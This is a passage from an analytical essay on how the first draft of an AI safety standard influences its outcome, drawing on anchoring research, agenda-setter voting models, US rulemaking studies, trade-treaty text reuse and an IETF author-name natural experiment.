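Experiments on contracts come closer to what happens when a committee receives a draft. A default term is one that the law supplies when a contract says nothing on the point. Korobkin (1998) found that negotiators valued a term more highly simply because it was the default. Korobkin's explanation was that people fear they will regret a bad result more if they caused it by changing something than if they left things alone, so a default can stay in place even when changing it costs nothing. Sunstein (2002), in *Switching the Default Rule*, reported a similar result from a survey of law students, who valued vacation time more when the default rule gave it to them.

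A clause in a draft standard resembles a default term because it stays in the text unless somebody acts. But a legal default already applies to the parties, whereas a draft clause has no force until the committee approves it, so members may find the clause easier to give up. A closer parallel is the pre-printed contract that one side brings to a negotiation. *Inertia and preference in contract negotiation* (1998), a companion article on the same psychology, examines the "form terms" in such contracts.

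If regret works the same way on a committee, it should make dangers hard to remove from a risk list. Suppose the draft requires a test for manipulation and a member thinks the test is worthless. If the member gets it deleted and a model later manipulates people on a large scale, everyone will know who proposed the deletion. If the test stays, the worst result is some wasted work. Dangers missing from the draft also tend to stay missing, because leaving them out requires no action from anyone.

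### Additions and deletions

Experiments on how people improve things suggest that people revising a draft are more likely to fill its gaps than to cut what is already there. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) describes eight experiments in which people looked for things to add and often failed to think of taking something away. One task was to make a grid pattern symmetrical by either shading more squares or erasing some. Of 94 participants, 73 added squares and 18 removed them, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*. People who edited a document were also more likely to add words than to remove them, according to UVA Magazine's *Adding complexity when we should be subtracting it*.

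People might add rather than delete because they overlook deletions, or because they consider both and prefer additions. An experiment with Lego bricks helps to separate these explanations. Participants had to improve a structure, and about 60% added bricks even though extra bricks cost them something and removing bricks was free. Among participants who were reminded that they could also remove bricks, the share fell to about 40%, according to The Loh Down on Science's *Less is More*. The reminder didn't make removal more attractive, so at least some of the participants who weren't reminded had probably not thought of it.

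People missed useful deletions more often when they had only one attempt or were thinking about something else. Both conditions are common in a comment period, when a member may have one chance to respond to a long draft alongside other work. If a drafter lists too many dangers, most of them will therefore probably stay, and the list will tend to grow with each draft. The same tendency could weaken a pass criterion. Members who dislike a badly designed test may add an exception to it when they should propose deleting it, and each exception gives developers another way to pass.

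It is less clear how much the tendency to add would help when a list is too short. The Lego builders had spare bricks in front of them, whereas a commenter has to think of the missing danger first. Commenters will probably find it easiest to add dangers similar to those already in the draft. If it lists biological and chemical weapons, they may add radiological weapons but not manipulation. The tendency also may not hold everywhere. *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), a commentary on the research, points out that when people imagine how events could have gone differently, they more readily undo something they did than add something they failed to do. People investigating an accident might therefore find fault with the tests a standard required before they noticed the tests it left out.

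### When a first number backfires

In the studies that Petrowsky and colleagues combined, ambitious opening offers also led to more negotiations without a deal and left the other side less satisfied. Both effects were about 0.4 standard deviations and remained after corrections for publication bias. In the team's own experiments, the other side's anger was the strongest explanation for these effects. Maaravi and colleagues found in *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014) that people were less willing to negotiate again with somebody who had opened aggressively. The drafter of a standard has to work with the same experts through several rounds of comments, so this reluctance could be a considerable problem.

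These drawbacks do not show up in many experiments. The Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* includes a criticism from Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School that some studies of first offers left out the negotiations that failed. Participants in a simulation may also be more eager to reach a deal than real negotiators. A drafter in an ISO committee faces less risk from such failures than a seller does, because one angry member cannot block the draft.

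Even a moderate opening can hurt the person who makes it. Maaravi and Levy (2017) studied first movers who ask for too little because they underestimate what the other side would accept. A government drafter who wrongly believes that developers will refuse any threshold below five points may write five when developers would have agreed to two. In experiments published in 2014 and 2016, Loschelder and colleagues found that when both sides secretly want the same thing on an issue, the first offer reveals this, and the other side can pretend to disagree and demand something in return. For example, if a government drafts a requirement for outside testing that a developer privately welcomes, the developer could act reluctant and "concede" the point in exchange for a looser pass criterion. Petrowsky and colleagues found that first movers lose out in some complex negotiations, but not on average.

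### Reducing the pull in a committee

None of these experiments gave a draft standard to a standards committee. Of the 374 results that Petrowsky and colleagues combined, 366 came from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, and 357 from one-time interactions. Applying them to a committee assumes that an effect on individuals in a single session persists through months of group argument among members who have their own evidence and often an employer's position to defend. Northcraft and Neale's estate agents are the closest comparison. They were professionals with a full file of evidence, but they worked alone and had no stake in the answer. Discussion might weaken an anchor if one member arrives with a well-supported number of their own, or strengthen it if each member takes the others' anchored estimates as independent confirmation.

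Knowing about anchoring does little to prevent it. *Anchor effects in appraisals* tested property students before and after a course that covered anchoring, and the effect persisted. In an earlier study, Röseler and colleagues found that warning people about anchors made no difference either.

Thinking of reasons the anchor is wrong works better. In Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments, the advantage of moving first weakened when negotiators focused on information that contradicted the other side's first offer, such as that side's alternatives if the talks failed. A government official who reads "five percentage points" in a developer's draft could ask what the developer would do if the committee rejected the whole standard. If it would face a stricter law, the developer can probably live with much less than five. Plous recommends imagining an equally extreme anchor on the opposite side.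 Here, the official might ask what the committee would think of a draft that allowed no increase at all.

The simplest precaution is to leave the number out of the first draft, as the consultants' guide to the one-text procedure recommends for contested figures. But if the committee then fills in the blank by open discussion, the first number mentioned becomes the anchor. The chair can avoid this by collecting every member's number in writing, with reasons, before sharing any of them.

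## Controlling what is put to the vote

Committee members may each have a preferred number, but they can vote only on the texts put before them. Political scientists call the person who decides what comes to a vote the agenda setter. The agenda setter's power depends largely on the amendment rule and the fallback. Under an open rule, voters can change the proposal, and under a closed rule they can only accept or reject it. The fallback is what applies if the committee agrees on nothing.

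Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out what a setter can get under a closed rule, with local referendums such as school budget votes in mind. A school board that wants to spend as much as possible proposes the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback, rather than the budget the middle voter would like best. In Oregon, a district's fallback depended on its 1916 tax base, increased by 6% a year, and was zero in many districts. The model predicts that districts with a zero fallback would approve larger budgets than similar districts with a high one, because their residents had to choose between the board's figure and nothing.

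### One number, yes or no

The same reasoning applies to a pass criterion. Suppose a committee is setting a limit on the share of dangerous requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, that a model may answer. Each member has a preferred limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it. The pivotal member, whose vote decides whether the draft passes, prefers a limit of m. Under simple majority voting, this is the median member, who has as many colleagues preferring stricter limits as laxer ones. Let q be the fallback limit and s the drafter's preferred limit.

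The pivotal member accepts any limit that is at least as close to m as the fallback is. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, and so does this calculation.) A drafter who wants a higher limit than the pivotal member therefore gets

min(s, m + |m − q|)

A drafter who wants a lower limit gets the mirror image:

max(s, m − |m − q|)

Suppose the committee has three voting members, who want limits of 1%, 2% and 5%, so m is 2%. The table shows what two drafters could get them to approve. The lax drafter wants 5% and the strict one wants 0%.

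| Fallback | Drafter wants | Closed rule, majority vote | Open rule, majority vote | Closed rule, everyone must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| 6% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| 3% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| 3% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

With a fallback of 6% and a closed majority vote, either drafter gets exactly what they want. The median member is four points away from the fallback, so that member would prefer either a 5% limit or a complete ban. The same three people would approve whichever one the drafter proposed. With a fallback of 3%, the lax drafter can at best keep the existing limit, and the strict drafter can get it no lower than 1%.

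Under an open rule the drafter's preferences make no difference. Any member can propose changing the draft to 2%, and a majority prefers 2% to every other limit.

A strict existing rule weakens a lax drafter because it gives the other members something worth keeping. If the existing limit is 6%, a median member who wants 2% still gains from a 5% draft. If the existing limit is 3%, the same draft would leave that member worse off. But the effect reverses once the existing rule is stricter than the median member wants. If the existing limit is 0%, that member would accept anything up to 4%, so the lax drafter would do better than with an existing limit of 3%. Romer and Rosenthal saw the same problem in "zero-base" budgeting, a 1970s plan to make US federal programmes justify their whole budget every few years. They argued that it could make agencies stronger, since Congress might approve an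 inflated budget for a programme it valued if the alternative was no budget.

The first standard on a new danger often replaces no earlier rule. In the example, having no rule amounts to a fallback of 100%, because a developer could release a model that answered every dangerous request. The median member would prefer any of the limits under discussion to that, so the drafter could choose freely among them. In this voting model, a drafter therefore has the most power over a first standard, and less over its revisions if the first standard ended up close to what the pivotal member wants.

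The distance rule is a simplification. Romer and Rosenthal assumed only that each voter has one favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Without the distance rule, the decisive voter may not be the median voter. In their example of a town replacing a bridge, the decisive voter changed several times as the old bridge improved.

Requiring everyone to agree moves power from the drafter to whoever is most content with the fallback. When the fallback is 6%, the member who wants 5% is only one point from their ideal and refuses anything below 4%. The other two would accept much lower limits, but even a drafter who wants a ban has to write 4%. When the fallback is 3%, the member who wants 5% refuses anything lower and the other two refuse anything higher, so the limit cannot move. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (Agranov, 2020), a survey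 of laboratory studies, describes a test of this by Kagel, Sung and Winter. They gave one member of a three-person committee a veto, which was worth more than the right to make the proposal.

### Buying votes

A limit on dangerous answers applies to everyone, but other parts of a standard benefit particular members, such as an exemption for one kind of product or a test that only one laboratory can run. David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model fits these parts better. In it, a committee divides a fixed sum, as legislators divide money among their districts. One member, chosen at random, proposes a division, and everybody votes on it. If it fails, the committee draws a new proposer and votes again, but members value money less the later they agree on it. The discount factor, δ, measures this effect. If δ is 0.8, a dollar agreed in the next round is worth 80 cents now, and if δ is 1, the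 members are perfectly patient.

A member will vote for a proposal that offers at least as much as they can expect from rejecting it. Each of the n members has an equal chance in the next round and so can expect 1/n of the sum on average, which is worth δ/n today. If the proposal needs k votes, including the proposer's own, the proposer pays δ/n to k − 1 members, gives the rest nothing, and keeps

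1 − (k − 1)δ/n

For a committee of five, the proposer's share is as follows.

| Votes needed | Patient members (δ = 1) | Impatient members (δ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (3 of 5) | 60% | 68% |
| Unanimity (5 of 5) | 20% | 36% |

In a five-member group under majority rule, the proposer offers shares to two members and nothing to the other two. Under unanimity, the proposer has to offer shares to all four. If the members are also patient, the proposer keeps 20%, an equal share, so the right to propose brings no advantage.

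An open rule reduces the proposer's share but delays the vote. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) analyses a version in which a second member, also chosen at random, either endorses the proposal, which brings it to a vote, or replaces it with an amendment. With 51 very patient members, the proposer keeps 51% under a closed rule and 27% under an open one. The proposer doesn't know who will get the chance to amend, and so offers seven members about 5% each, enough to make them endorse the proposal. Another 18 get about 2% each, enough for a yes vote but not for an endorsement, and 25 get nothing. Because only seven of the other 50 members would endorse the proposal, the committee goes through about six rounds of amendments, on average, before it votes. With a discount factor of 0.5, the delay reduces the value of the shares so much that even the members who don't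 write the proposal can expect slightly less than under a closed rule.

Britz and Gersbach suggest letting a small, representative committee bargain under an open rule and then having the whole body vote yes or no on the result. ISO's procedure has roughly this form, although the experts in a working group may not represent the national bodies that vote later.

### Several issues at once

When a committee chooses a single number, majority voting under an open rule settles on the median member's choice. But a whole standard covers many issues, and majority preferences can then be circular: one majority prefers the second text to the first, another prefers the third to the second, and a third prefers the first to the third. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that in such cases someone who controls the order of proposals can lead the voters from any text to any other through a series of majority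 votes.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three voters and four options. Suppose a committee has a current text and a drafter who can propose three alternatives. The drafter prefers Draft 3, then Draft 2, then Draft 1, then the current text. The members rank them differently.

| Member | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
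| A | Current text | Draft 3 | Draft 2 | Draft 1 |
| B | Draft 2 | Draft 1 | Current text | Draft 3 |
| C | Draft 1 | Current text | Draft 3 | Draft 2 |

The drafter first proposes Draft 1, which beats the current text with the votes of B and C. Draft 2 then beats Draft 1 with the votes of A and B, and Draft 3 beats Draft 2 with the votes of A and C. The committee has adopted Draft 3, although all three members prefer the text they started with.

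McKelvey's theorem assumes that members compare only the two texts in front of them, without considering later votes. Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that a drafter who has to fix the order of proposals in advance has less control when members look ahead. In the example, this drafter could get Draft 2 but not Draft 3. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues, however, that real legislatures and committees use a wider range of voting procedures than such models include, and that some of these give whoever sets the agenda more influence, even over voters who look ahead.

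Ali and colleagues went further by considering a drafter who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. They found that with at least three votes, this drafter gets Draft 3 passed even when the members have perfect foresight. Voting down Draft 1 would not save the current text, because the drafter could use the two remaining votes to reach Draft 2. The first vote is therefore effectively a choice between Draft 2 and Draft 3, and A and C prefer Draft 3.

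This works only if, for every text except the drafter's favourite, there is another text that both the drafter and a majority prefer to it. In the usual models of policy, this condition almost always holds when three or more issues are open and generally fails with one or two. So a drafter who could not get a laxer limit passed in a separate vote might get it passed in a package with the test method and the reporting rules. Committees could protect themselves by voting on the limit separately. A veto also protects them. If all three members in the example had to agree, the current text would stay, because A prefers it to every draft. Members might also resist by voting as a bloc, although Ali and colleagues leave open how well this would work.

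### Why deadlines help the drafter

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, members accept less when they lose by waiting, so the proposer's share rises from 60% to 68% under majority rule and from 20% to 36% under unanimity. The effect is strongest at a final deadline, if rejecting the last proposal leaves everyone with nothing. Even a tiny share is then better than rejection, so in theory the proposer can keep almost the whole sum under either voting rule.

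Ali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. If members know when the last vote will be, the drafter can make a credible final offer. If talks can continue indefinitely, members fear that the drafter will reopen whatever they approve, so they refuse changes they would otherwise welcome. Without a deadline, the drafter in the example gets only Draft 1. A drafter never does worse with a deadline than without one, and so may benefit from inventing one, for instance by declaring a crisis. When the committee is dividing something up and needs at most a two-thirds majority, the drafter can get everything if the deadline becomes known three votes in advance.

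Under both models, a deadline should strengthen the drafter, provided that enough members find the fallback worse than the draft. The plastics negotiators in Geneva had a deadline, but many countries preferred no treaty to the chair's text. In an ISO committee, the 36-month limit on projects puts pressure on members who badly want a standard, but not on those who would be happy without one. Deadlines also leave less time to write a rival text, which should help anyone who already has a full draft when a government announces a date. The US government announced one in December 2026 for carrying out the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies.

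### What happens in the laboratory

In experiments with these games, drafters do better than the other members but worse than the theory predicts. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested the idea that a bureau with a monopoly on proposals can impose its favourite of the options that voters prefer to the fallback. In their experiments, the monopoly allowed the bureau to bargain with the voters, but not to impose that outcome.

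Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, measured the gap between theory and behaviour by having groups of five students divide $25. The sum shrank by a fifth after each failed round. Some groups played under a closed rule and others under an open one.

| | Equal share | Predicted for the proposer | Average kept by the proposer in accepted offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rule | $5 | $17 | $8.30 |
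| Open rule | $5 | $13 | $6.21 |

Results under the two rules differed in the predicted direction, but the proposer's advantage over an equal share was only about a quarter of the predicted size under the closed rule and less than a sixth under the open rule. Proposers had good reason to hold back, because under both rules the students rejected every first-round offer below $4 and accepted almost every offer of $5 or more. They seem to have treated an equal share as the least they should get, without working out what a rejection would cost them. But they showed little concern for anyone else, and most voted for proposals that gave two people nothing as long as their own share was acceptable.

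Inexperience explains part of the gap. In a second experiment, Frechette and colleagues ran 25 elections instead of 15 and added a participant who followed a computer program that made increasingly greedy proposals. By the last three elections, proposers were asking for $12.05 on average, compared with $9.22 at the end of the first experiment. The program proposed the predicted division, or something close to it, three times, and none of the members whose votes these offers were meant to win voted yes. A slightly more generous split of $15, $5 and $5 passed all three times the program proposed it, but none of the students proposed it.

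These results are typical. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) analysed data from every majority-rule experiment on the Baron and Ferejohn model up to 2018. Proposers asked for more than they offered others, most groups agreed without delay, and the most common winning coalition was the smallest possible. Experience and communication brought the results closer to the theory's predictions. But when a proposal failed, members retaliated against the proposer and the proposer's supporters, which the theory doesn't allow for. Baranski and Morton suggest that fear of retaliation may discourage greedy proposals.

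Standards committees talk constantly, so the effect of communication on bargaining matters. Agranov reports that under majority rule most of the talk was private, and members competed for a place in the coalition by telling the proposer how little they would accept, which raised the proposer's share. Under unanimity most of the talk was public and concerned fairness, and the divisions became more equal. A drafter who needs only a majority may therefore gain from consulting members one at a time, while the other members would do better to discuss the draft openly.

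Unanimity also slowed agreement, which the theory does not predict. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2015) found that first proposals failed more often under unanimity and in larger groups. More people had to agree, and many of them refused anything less than an equal share.

Some evidence, however, suggests that agenda setters can be powerful. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which grew partly out of a real committee decision, concluded that in some circumstances a person can control a group's choice through the agenda alone. It did not establish how common those circumstances are.

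The experiments suggest that the formula gives the most a drafter could get when setting the limit on dangerous answers. With a fallback of 3%, the formula gives a strict drafter 1%, but that leaves the median member no better off than under the fallback. A member who behaved like the students would probably vote no, so a cautious drafter would propose something like 1.5%.

### How standards bodies differ from the models

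*The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 2012) calls the model's structure restrictive. The model can't predict anything until one specifies what the setter and the voters want, the rules, whether voters look ahead, and who knows what. Standards committees differ from the model on several of these points.

ISO and IEC members can comment on a draft but cannot amend it themselves, so the amendment rule is neither open nor closed. The drafter has more control than under an open rule, where a majority could insert 2% against the drafter's wishes. But the drafter also learns from the comments which changes would win votes, and risks losing the enquiry vote by ignoring too many comments.

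The voting threshold lies between a majority and unanimity, which changes who is pivotal. Suppose twelve participating members vote on an enquiry draft and nobody abstains. No more than a quarter of the votes may be against, so at least nine members must vote yes. If the draft would tighten an existing limit of 6%, the pivotal member is the ninth strictest. If that member wants 4%, a drafter who wants a ban can get no lower than 2%, even if the median member would accept 0%. Compared with majority voting, the rule protects the existing limit and the members who are content with it.

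In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the fallback and everybody knows what it is. In a standards committee, members may disagree about what would follow a failed vote. A regulator might write its own rules, developers might carry on under their own safety frameworks, or another body might publish a competing standard. A drafter who convinces the other members that the fallback is worse than they thought can get them to accept more of what the drafter wants. A large AI company may be able to change the fallback by lobbying for or against the law that would apply without a standard.

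Winning the vote also guarantees less than it does in the models. A town that approves a school budget has to pay for it, but developers can ignore a voluntary standard. A strict drafter could get a 0% limit through the committee and have no developer adopt it.

The models also assume that voters know exactly what each option would mean for them. A committee member may not know what share of dangerous requests current models answer, or how much it would cost to get that share below 2%. A drafter who works for a developer probably does. Members who don't know might trust the draft, which would give the drafter more power than the formula implies, or they might vote no out of caution. The drafter has to guess what the members would accept and can ask for too much.

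In *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, Eavey (1987) tested competition between proposers in three-person committees and found that simply adding a second proposer was not enough to limit the power of the first. The effect of a second drafter probably depends largely on whether the two drafters want different things. If two developers each drafted a limit and both preferred a lax one, the committee might end up choosing between 4% and 5%.

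## How much of a first draft survives in rules, treaties and technical standards

A researcher using a voting model can calculate how much the drafter gained because the model specifies the members' preferences and the fallback. Outsiders to a real negotiation rarely know either. They can usually see the first draft and the final text, and sometimes the comments, so they try to infer the drafter's influence from how much of the draft survived.

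This inference is risky, because a draft can survive for different reasons. Suppose the five-point threshold in the invented cyberattack clause reaches publication unchanged. The drafter may have had the power to get a number that the committee would not have chosen on its own. Or the drafter may have wanted ten but written five because they expected the committee to refuse. Or perhaps five was a good number that any competent drafter would have written, in which case it made no difference who wrote the draft.

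### Counting the words that stay

The most direct way to measure how much of a draft survives is to compare it with the final text word by word. Political scientists have done this for the European Union, where the Commission proposes nearly all laws and the Parliament and the Council amend them. Cross and Hermansson (2017), in *Legislative amendments and informal politics in the European Union*, measured the minimum edit distance between proposals and final laws, which is the smallest number of changes that turns one text into the other. Their program, described in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation with a Novel Minimum-Edit-Distance Algorithm*, works article by article, counts insertions, deletions, substitutions and moved passages, and can handle far more text than human readers could.

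A program of this kind does not measure how much each word matters. The pass criterion in the cyberattack clause is 33 words long. Changing "five" to "fifty" would leave 97% of it intact but make the test almost worthless. Reordering the rule could change most of the sentence without affecting any developer. These errors may partly cancel out over hundreds of laws, but for a single text the percentage is a poor guide to who got what they wanted. Counting how many risks survived from one draft of the EU's Code of Practice to the next has a similar problem.

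Much EU law now comes out of informal talks between the three institutions, a major change in procedure. Even studies of many laws have produced conflicting results on whether this change means less of the Commission's draft survives. Thomas Laloux points out that Cross and Hermansson found amendments more likely to succeed when the talks were informal, whereas Kreppel (2018) found no robust effect.

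Some clauses may also survive because nobody looked at them closely. *Legislating or rubber‐stamping?* compares about 1,700 Swiss bills before and after parliament debated them between 1995 and 2015. It assumes that members of parliament have too little time to examine everything, and so choose which bills to work on. This would help the drafter even if the neglected clauses were bad and the drafter didn't try to guess what members would accept.

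### What comments change

US regulations leave a better record than most laws, because an agency must publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and explain in the final rule how it dealt with them. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) used these explanations to study 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, each limiting toxic air pollution from one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. Law students read the agency's account of the significant comments and recorded whether each resulting change made the rule stricter or weaker.

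On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA changed the text in response to 13 of them. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of rules with large economic effects, found changes in response to 42% of the issues raised. The proposed text therefore survived on about 41% of the contested points in the EPA study and 58% in the Mercatus study. These figures exclude uncontested points, so the share of the whole text that survived must have been higher. In the Mercatus study, requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often.

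Of the significant changes to the air-pollution rules, 83% weakened them, usually by removing a requirement. People in experiments tend to overlook deletions when asked to improve something, but a company that would have to pay for a requirement has a reason to consider deleting it. Companies and their trade associations sent an average of 35 comments per rule, while public interest groups sent 2.4 and commented on fewer than half of the rules. If developers write most of the comments on an AI standard, a long risk list may therefore shrink, even though the experiments suggest it would grow.

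The law may also favour deletions. If the EPA changes a proposal too much, it has to publish a second one and take comments again, and opponents can more easily complain of being surprised by a new requirement than by the removal of an old one. Wagner and colleagues suggest this may be why the agency rejected more than half of the requests to strengthen a rule but only about a third of the requests to weaken one. The same law protects the basic design of the first draft, because the agency can lower a number by editing the draft but would have to start again to adopt a different kind of rule.

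These figures have several weaknesses. The students often disagreed about how to classify a change and could not reliably separate large changes from small ones. On the least reliable measure, their agreement score was 0.36, below the 0.75 the researchers wanted. The agency's explanations also rarely named the commenter, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry had asked for the weaker rules. To support this, they found that rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56.

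The 83% could also exaggerate what industry gained if the EPA expected industry to bargain it down and so proposed stricter rules than it wanted. Wagner and colleagues doubt this, because a court considers each objection separately and gives an agency no credit for compromising with industry overall, and because the agency can't predict how many objections it will receive. Environmental groups also won five of the six cases that reached a judgment, which suggests that at least some final rules were laxer than the law allowed. But the researchers couldn't test the idea directly because they had no access to the agency's earliest internal draft.

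Who comments seems to matter in other agencies too. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not, and the influence of business grew with its share of the comments. This could be because business has more power, but its comments may also be more useful. *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013) examined letters about the Volcker Rule, a part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act that restricts banks from trading for their own profit. About 91% of the roughly 8,000 letters were copies or variants of one form letter. The other letters from private individuals averaged 86 words and mostly expressed anger at the banks, whereas those from financial trade groups averaged about 4,000 words and contained detailed legal arguments, often with data. Even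 an unbiased agency would probably have found more to use in the trade groups' letters.

### Before the first draft

An agency's published proposal is a first draft in the sense that others can now comment on it, but many people may already have helped to shape it. For each of the 90 air-pollution rules, the EPA recorded an average of 178 contacts with outside groups before it published anything. Nearly half were replies to its own requests for information or further letters about them. The informal contacts, such as meetings, calls and unrequested letters, came overwhelmingly from one side:

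| Group | Informal contacts per rule before the proposal |
|---|---|
| Industry | 84 |
| State regulators | 9 |
| Public interest groups | 0.7 |

Some companies draft rules themselves. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who spent about nine months turning the company's own operating practices into a draft regulation. The draft and its supporting explanation ran to 300 pages, and the company gave them to the EPA before the agency had started work. The official thought the draft had "a tremendous impact". Anyone who compared the EPA's proposal with the final rule would credit the agency with whatever survived, although the company had written the earliest text.

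Krawiec found a similar imbalance in the meeting logs of five financial regulators. Between the signing of the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 and the first proposed version of the Volcker Rule in October 2011, financial firms, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for 93.1% of the recorded meetings about the rule. J.P. Morgan Chase alone had 27, while all the public interest groups, unions, senators and other outsiders combined had 31. Krawiec counted a meeting once for each organisation that attended, so a single large gathering could add many to either side's total. The logs record only attempts at influence, and Krawiec says they can't show whether the regulators wrote a different rule as a result.

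*Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development* (Naughton, Schmid and colleagues, 2009) comes closer to showing an effect. It covers 36 rules for which the US Department of Transportation asked for comments, through an advance notice, before writing a proposal. An analysis of almost 500 of these early comments found that commenters influenced the content of the later rules and helped to block rules they did not want. The blocking is especially relevant to risk lists, because if someone persuades a drafter to leave out a danger before the first draft appears, a comparison of the first and final drafts will show no change.

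Still, Naughton and colleagues could not assign the early comments at random. The department may already have favored what the commenters wanted, or the commenters may have asked only for what they thought they could get. Agencies also choose when to issue an advance notice, and may do so when they are unusually open to suggestions.

Many agency drafts must also pass review by the White House's Office of Management and Budget before publication. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 of these reviews. Rules were more likely to change when interest groups lobbied the office. This was also true when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. An agency that expects this review has a reason to soften its draft beforehand, which would make the office look less influential than it is.

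### Treaty text that countries reuse

Treaty drafters often start with text from an older treaty. The United States and eleven other countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in 2016. To measure how much of its text came from earlier agreements, Todd Allee and Andrew Lugg compared it with 74 trade agreements its members had signed since 1995 in *Who Wrote the Rules for the Trans-Pacific Partnership?* (2016). The ten closest matches were all American agreements, and the drafters borrowed even more heavily in some controversial chapters, including the one on investment.

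American power is the obvious explanation for the copied text, but familiarity and boilerplate explain it almost as well. Six of the eleven partners already had trade agreements with the United States, so American negotiators knew what wording those governments would accept, and the governments knew how it worked in practice. The copied text also includes a lot of legal boilerplate that no country would bother to fight over.

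Later events help to separate the effect of the wording from the influence of the country that proposed it. The United States withdrew in January 2017, which left the other eleven countries free to rewrite the agreement. They suspended 22 provisions, many on intellectual property, and kept almost everything else in the version they signed in 2018. Much of the American wording therefore survived after the United States had stopped negotiating. The remaining countries may have thought the wording was good, or may not have wanted to reopen a bargain that had taken years to reach. But they also hoped the United States would return, so it still had some influence.

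### Arriving early at a standards body

In *Setting International Standards* (2003), Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe argued that European companies often did better than American ones at ISO and IEC because of how each side organises its standards work at home. A typical European country has one recognised national body, which passes on news of international proposals and collects its members' views. The American system is split among many competing organisations, so American companies tend to hear about a proposal later, when others have already settled much of the text. Latecomers then have to pay to adapt their products to a standard that suits other companies' products.

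If Mattli and Büthe are right, companies from the world's largest economy lost influence because they were late, which is hard to reconcile with the view that strong parties get their way whoever writes the first draft. But their evidence comes largely from surveys in which companies described their own experience, and a company that got the standard it wanted may exaggerate how much its early start helped. Early companies may also have the most expertise, in which case their proposals might have succeeded anyway.

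### Hiding the author's name

In all these cases, a different author would also have written a different text, so researchers cannot separate the author's influence from the text's. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) studies a setting where the two can be separated. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can send it a draft, which it posts online for six months. The draft then expires unless its authors revise it or the IETF publishes it.

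The IETF announced each new draft by email, with a list of its authors. As submissions multiplied around 2000, clerical staff began to shorten some of the lists to "et al.", mostly in the rush before meetings and apparently without regard to who the authors were. The full list remained on the front page of the draft.

Simcoe and Waguespack compared drafts by people who had and had not chaired an IETF working group, a role much like a journal editor's. Their main sample was 3,719 drafts that individuals submitted on their own initiative between 2000 and 2003. Their simplest model implies the following publication rates.

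| Announcement | No chair among the authors | Chair among the authors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names shown | 5.5% | 15.5% | 10 points |
| Names hidden | 0.5% | 3.9% | 3.4 points |

Drafts with hidden names did worse even when no author was a chair, probably because drafts sent in the rush before a meeting got less attention or were less polished. The effect of showing a chair's name is therefore the difference between the chairs' advantage when names were visible and when they were hidden. That advantage was 10 percentage points when readers of the email could see the name and 3.4 points when they could not, so the visible name accounts for 6.6 points, or about two-thirds of the chairs' advantage. *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), the published version of the paper, puts the share at up to three-quarters.

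Differences in quality could explain this result only if the staff happened to hide the chairs' names on their weaker drafts. Anticipation is also an unlikely explanation, because the authors had finished writing before anyone shortened the list. This is the only study described here that can separate the effect of an author's standing from the effects of quality and anticipation.

A chair's name seems to have helped a draft by attracting readers. When the name was visible, people discussed the draft on more mailing lists, which can improve a draft as well as publicise it. Simcoe and Waguespack also checked whether chairs were getting weak work published, by counting how often US patents cited the published drafts. They found no clear difference between chairs and other authors, and tentatively concluded that readers used the name as a reasonable guide to quality.

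The estimate rests on only 127 drafts in which a chair's name was missing. When the researchers also controlled for how many documents an author had already published with the IETF, hiding a chair's name no longer had a separate effect, but hiding a much-published author's name still did. Readers may have been responding to a track record more than to a title. Because the experiment did not vary who wrote first, it measures the value of a known author rather than the value of having the first draft.

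The advantage of a visible name disappeared in a second sample of 1,326 drafts on working groups' agendas, many of which the groups had in effect commissioned. The IETF published 47% of these drafts, compared with 7% of those that individuals submitted unasked. Part of that gap must be because groups take on more promising work, but a draft on the agenda also has people committed to reading and revising it. On this evidence, a well-known AI developer would gain most from its name before a committee has decided whose draft to work on.

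## How a first draft settles which dangers count

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with the AI Act, has one of the most complete public records of any AI safety standard. Readers can compare the risk lists in the four versions the European Commission published: the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) the following March, and the final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) in July.

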